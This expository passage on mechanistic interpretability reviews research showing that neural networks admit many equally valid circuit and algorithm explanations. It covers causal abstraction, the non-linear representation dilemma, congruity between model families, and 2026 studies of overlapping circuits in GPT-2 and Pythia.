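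An interchange intervention could also distinguish these two interpretations. Suppose we run the network on 0 and 1, then replace the activation of the unit that holds "P or Q" with its value from a run on 1 and 1. Under the first formula, the output should stay at 1, and under the second it should change to 0. Both interpretations are consistent only because Méloux and colleagues test consistency on normal runs and not on swaps. Combining the two approaches' tests should therefore eliminate some explanations.

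The tests do exclude many candidates. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 ways to build XOR from simpler gates, and only four fitted this second network with an IIA of 1.

### What changes the number of explanations

They then trained many networks on simple logic gates, and varied the number of units in each hidden layer.

| Approach | Median number of explanations, 2 units per layer | Median number, 5 units per layer |
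|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the algorithm-first search, and none had exactly one in the circuit-first search. The circuit-first counts are too low because, to save time, that search skipped circuits that included most of the network.

Training one network to compute several gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and then stopped changing significantly. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall, because a network that computes more gates has fewer units to spare for each. The fall also fits the contravariance principle, the principle that harder requirements leave fewer solutions.

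Checking every circuit in a larger network is impossible, but the researchers found a way to estimate the minimum number of valid circuits in one. They trained a network with two layers of 128 units, followed by several much smaller layers, to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. The small layers contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could connect to any of these, so the complete network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

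### Do we need a single explanation?

Méloux and colleagues consider several responses. One is that an explanation only has to be useful, so alternatives don't matter if the one we have lets us predict or control the network. This is reasonable if all the candidates predict the same result for what we plan to do. The two XOR formulas give the same output on every normal run, so either would do for predicting it. But they give different results if someone changes an intermediate value, so anyone who wants to edit the network needs to know which is right.

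If we want a single explanation, we could adopt stricter criteria. An obvious one is to prefer the smallest circuit, but in these experiments that still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also question rejecting a completely different explanation just because it uses one more unit. They see more promise in requiring explanations to account for the parts they leave out, or to pass several kinds of test.

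It may also be impossible to narrow the explanations down to one. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make the same predictions, so no experiment can distinguish them.

These were toy networks trained on toy tasks, so the problem might not affect large language models. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility, but they think anyone who believes the problem disappears in larger networks should show why.

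### Causal abstraction

The theory of *causal abstraction* defines more exactly when an algorithm describes a network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, which should help researchers avoid "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

The theory uses a mapping τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm. According to a definition that Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published in 2019, the mapping has to meet two conditions. Every state of the algorithm must correspond to at least one state of the network, and every permitted intervention on the algorithm must have a counterpart in the network with the same effect. If i is an intervention on the network and ω(i) is its counterpart in the algorithm, then

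τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i).

In the simplest version, each variable of the algorithm has its own separate set of units. Networks often spread information across units, so researchers usually apply a reversible function φ to a layer's activations h first and look for the variables in the result. To intervene on a variable, they compute φ(h), replace the part that belongs to that variable, and apply the inverse of φ to get activations back.

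For example, suppose an algorithm has two variables, p and q, and the network stores them in two units as

h₁ = p + q
h₂ = p − q.

Neither unit holds p or q alone, because the activations are h₁ = p + q and h₂ = p − q. If p is 3 and q is 1, the activations are 4 and 2. We can still recover p as (h₁ + h₂)/2 and q as (h₁ − h₂)/2. To change p to 5 and leave q at 1, we set the activations to 6 and 4.

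Researchers don't usually know φ in advance. A method called *distributed alignment search* starts with an arbitrary φ and adjusts it, much as training adjusts a network's weights, until swaps in the network have the effects the algorithm predicts. Most researchers restrict φ to linear functions, like the one in this example.

### When any algorithm fits

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved the theorem mentioned earlier, which says that if φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that can do the task. It holds under these conditions:

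- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if it is infinitely long. This is true of all possible texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The second and third conditions show roughly why the theorem is true. If no two inputs produce the same activations, the activations identify the input, and φ can use it to compute the value of any variable in any algorithm. If every output is reachable, then after a swap, the inverse of φ can map to activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. The network doesn't have to compute the variable because φ does, much as in the triviality arguments about rocks.

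Sutter and colleagues also showed that a computer can find such mappings in practice. They used Pythia, a family of language models built for research, and indirect object identification, the task of working out who received something. The proposed algorithm records the order of the names in a single intermediate variable and uses it to choose the answer.

When φ was a multilayer neural network, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size with an IIA of 100%. An untrained model has random weights and can't do the task, so the match can't show that the model uses the algorithm.

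Linear functions gave more believable results. In the largest of these models (410 million parameters), the linear match improved as the model learned the task and became nearly perfect only at the end of training, while the most powerful φ matched almost perfectly throughout.

We could respond to the theorem by restricting φ, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how powerful φ should be. They call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Some networks seem to store information non-linearly, and a linear φ would miss it. A more powerful φ might find that information, or might do the computation itself. Sutter and colleagues recommend a linear φ if there is good reason to think that the network stores the relevant information linearly. But even a linear φ sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy on the task, so it may have been doing part of the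 computation.

Testing the mapping on new inputs also helps. In one experiment, the IIA was low when the test sentences used different names from those used to find φ. The theorem guarantees that a matching φ exists, but not that anyone can use a limited set of examples to find one that also works on others. This supports Geiger and colleagues' view that a good explanation should predict what a system will do in new cases.

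### Comparing families of implementations

If several algorithms can fit one network, comparing two networks by finding one algorithm for each may give the wrong answer. Sun and Toneva compare families of implementations instead.

They estimate whether two networks belong to the same family as follows:

1. Make two variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
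2. Take a variant of the first network and check whether its activations are at least as similar to those of its sibling as to those of a variant of the second network. Score 1 for yes and 0 for no.
3. Do the same starting from a variant of the second network.
4. Repeat this n times and add up the scores to get s.

The final result, which they call *congruity*, is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the networks belong to the same family, a sibling should be closer only about half the time. Each round then adds about 1 to the total, so s is close to n and congruity is close to 1. If the sibling is always closer, each round adds 2, so congruity is 0. Sun and Toneva measure similarity by how well a linear function predicts one network's activations from the other's.

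Besides the six hand-written procedures, Sun and Toneva applied the method to pre-trained language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The task was again to work out who received something. Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, used the same circuit, while Pythia models used a different one.

The congruity results were consistent with those studies, averaging 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. If this pattern holds, researchers could explain a large model by studying a small one from the same family. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

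The method assumes that the changes in step 1 don't affect the algorithm, that the variants are a fair sample of the family, and that a linear comparison can detect the differences that matter. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each language model by changing parts outside the circuits that earlier researchers had found. If a model has more than one circuit for the task, some of these changes may have affected another one. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in design and training data, which could make their activations less similar even if they used the same algorithm. However, the variants of each hand-written procedure also differed in design, and their congruity was still high.

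Like Sutter and colleagues, Sun and Toneva have to restrict the mappings they allow, because otherwise all the families would be the same. Congruity also doesn't identify the shared algorithm, which someone still has to work out for at least one network in the family.

### Almost separate circuits in GPT-2

Several studies from 2026 looked for multiple circuits in real language models, as Méloux and colleagues had done in toy networks. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could do the name task with all other connections cut, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit.

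Both circuits always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the model's total, and shared 96. The researchers found pairs like this for all the other tasks they tried. Across 20 circuits for the name task, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in all of them.

Chen and colleagues argue that this is different from a backup, which becomes active only when something else fails. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, circuits with little overlap should be common. Each connection contributes a small amount to the model's decision, and a large model has so many possible subsets of connections that many will have almost the same total, just as different handfuls of coins can have the same value. If the right answer scores far enough above the alternatives, small differences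 between the totals don't change the decision.

The circuits are more alike than their small overlap suggests. The 11 shared connections did the task with over 90% accuracy on their own, and three of them reached 86.7%. Removing any one of those three from the full model made almost no difference, while removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. Chen and colleagues deny that the three are essential, because they found good circuits without them when they handled two sentence patterns separately. For the combined task, though, the circuits seem to have combined an important shared core with many replaceable connections.

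The number of possible circuits also depended on how much the circuits had to do. With another search method, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6% when circuits only had to choose the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the probabilities the model gave to every possible next word. Training a toy network on more tasks has a similar effect.

### Many circuits for one mechanism

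Two circuits can share few connections and still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task. The model reads a series of unrelated words, such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. Four sets of words each came from a different frequency band, from rare to very common, and a fifth set mixed the bands in natural proportions. The researchers searched each of five Pythia models three times per set and found 75 circuits in total.

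At first, the models seemed to have specialised circuits for rare and common words. Circuits for rare words were larger in four of the five models, and two circuits for the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two for different bands (38.5% versus 36.6% in the largest model).

To test whether the differences mattered, the team started with the connections that appeared in the circuits for all five sets of words, then added those unique to one set. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on words from that set and by 73 points on words from the others, so the supposedly specialised connections were almost equally useful for all words. Only 1% to 2% of these connections turned up in all three searches.

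In all but the smallest model, the connections found for at least three of the five sets of words were enough to achieve nearly all of the complete circuits' performance. Interchange interventions supported this result. When the team replaced activations from a run on one band with those from a run on another, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time in the four larger models.

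Makou and colleagues call these misleading differences *phantom specialization*. The search removes connections one at a time. When several routes through the network can do the same job, small details of the data can determine which route the search keeps. Larger models probably have more of these alternative routes. In the smallest model, an average of 74% of a circuit's connections appeared for all five sets of words, compared with 27% in the largest.

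A test that never detects differences would give the same results, so the researchers also trained small networks to use two different rules, copying from the prompt and giving a memorised answer. The tests correctly showed that these networks used different mechanisms. The study looked only at connections between large components, so specialisation could still exist at a finer level.

The way researchers test a circuit can also hide the problem. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, even those the search removed. In the largest model, the shared core's measured accuracy was 85 percentage points higher with this method than with only the selected connections.

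### When the model is unsure

Researchers often support an explanation by changing a group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is necessary. One test question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the main character is Simba. Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. In all three small models tested, this made the model prefer "Simba".

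Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Depending on the model, four, seven or eight neurons were enough. Across all questions and models, the complete group changed the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

This happened in 13 of the 15 cases in which the model had only a small preference for the right answer, compared with 4 of the 13 in which its preference was larger. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, and the study was small. Still, the pattern makes sense, because when the preference is small, many small subsets could each change the result. The separate subsets may therefore be parts of one mechanism rather than different mechanisms.

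A group of neurons can also affect the answer without containing any information about the question. In another experiment, a model chose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But the 12 neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, and replacing them with activations from other questions changed almost nothing. The answer depended on a constant signal from these neurons, but there was no sign that they stored the capital.

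### When different circuits are different mechanisms

Some differences between circuits seem to matter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for several versions of the same task, such as sentences with different numbers of people. A circuit for one version often failed on another. In 86 of 136 pairs, the circuit for one version worked on the other, but not vice versa. In these cases, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may be separate but partly overlap. Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were, which may be why their circuits transferred so much better.

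The explanation a researcher finds also depends on the size of the components studied. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of large components, such as attention heads, shared most of their parts even when the tasks were unrelated. Circuits made of single neurons overlapped only when the tasks were closely related, but they were much less consistent within a task. A researcher who studied large components could conclude that one circuit does almost everything, while one who studied single neurons in the same model could conclude that even a single task has many circuits.
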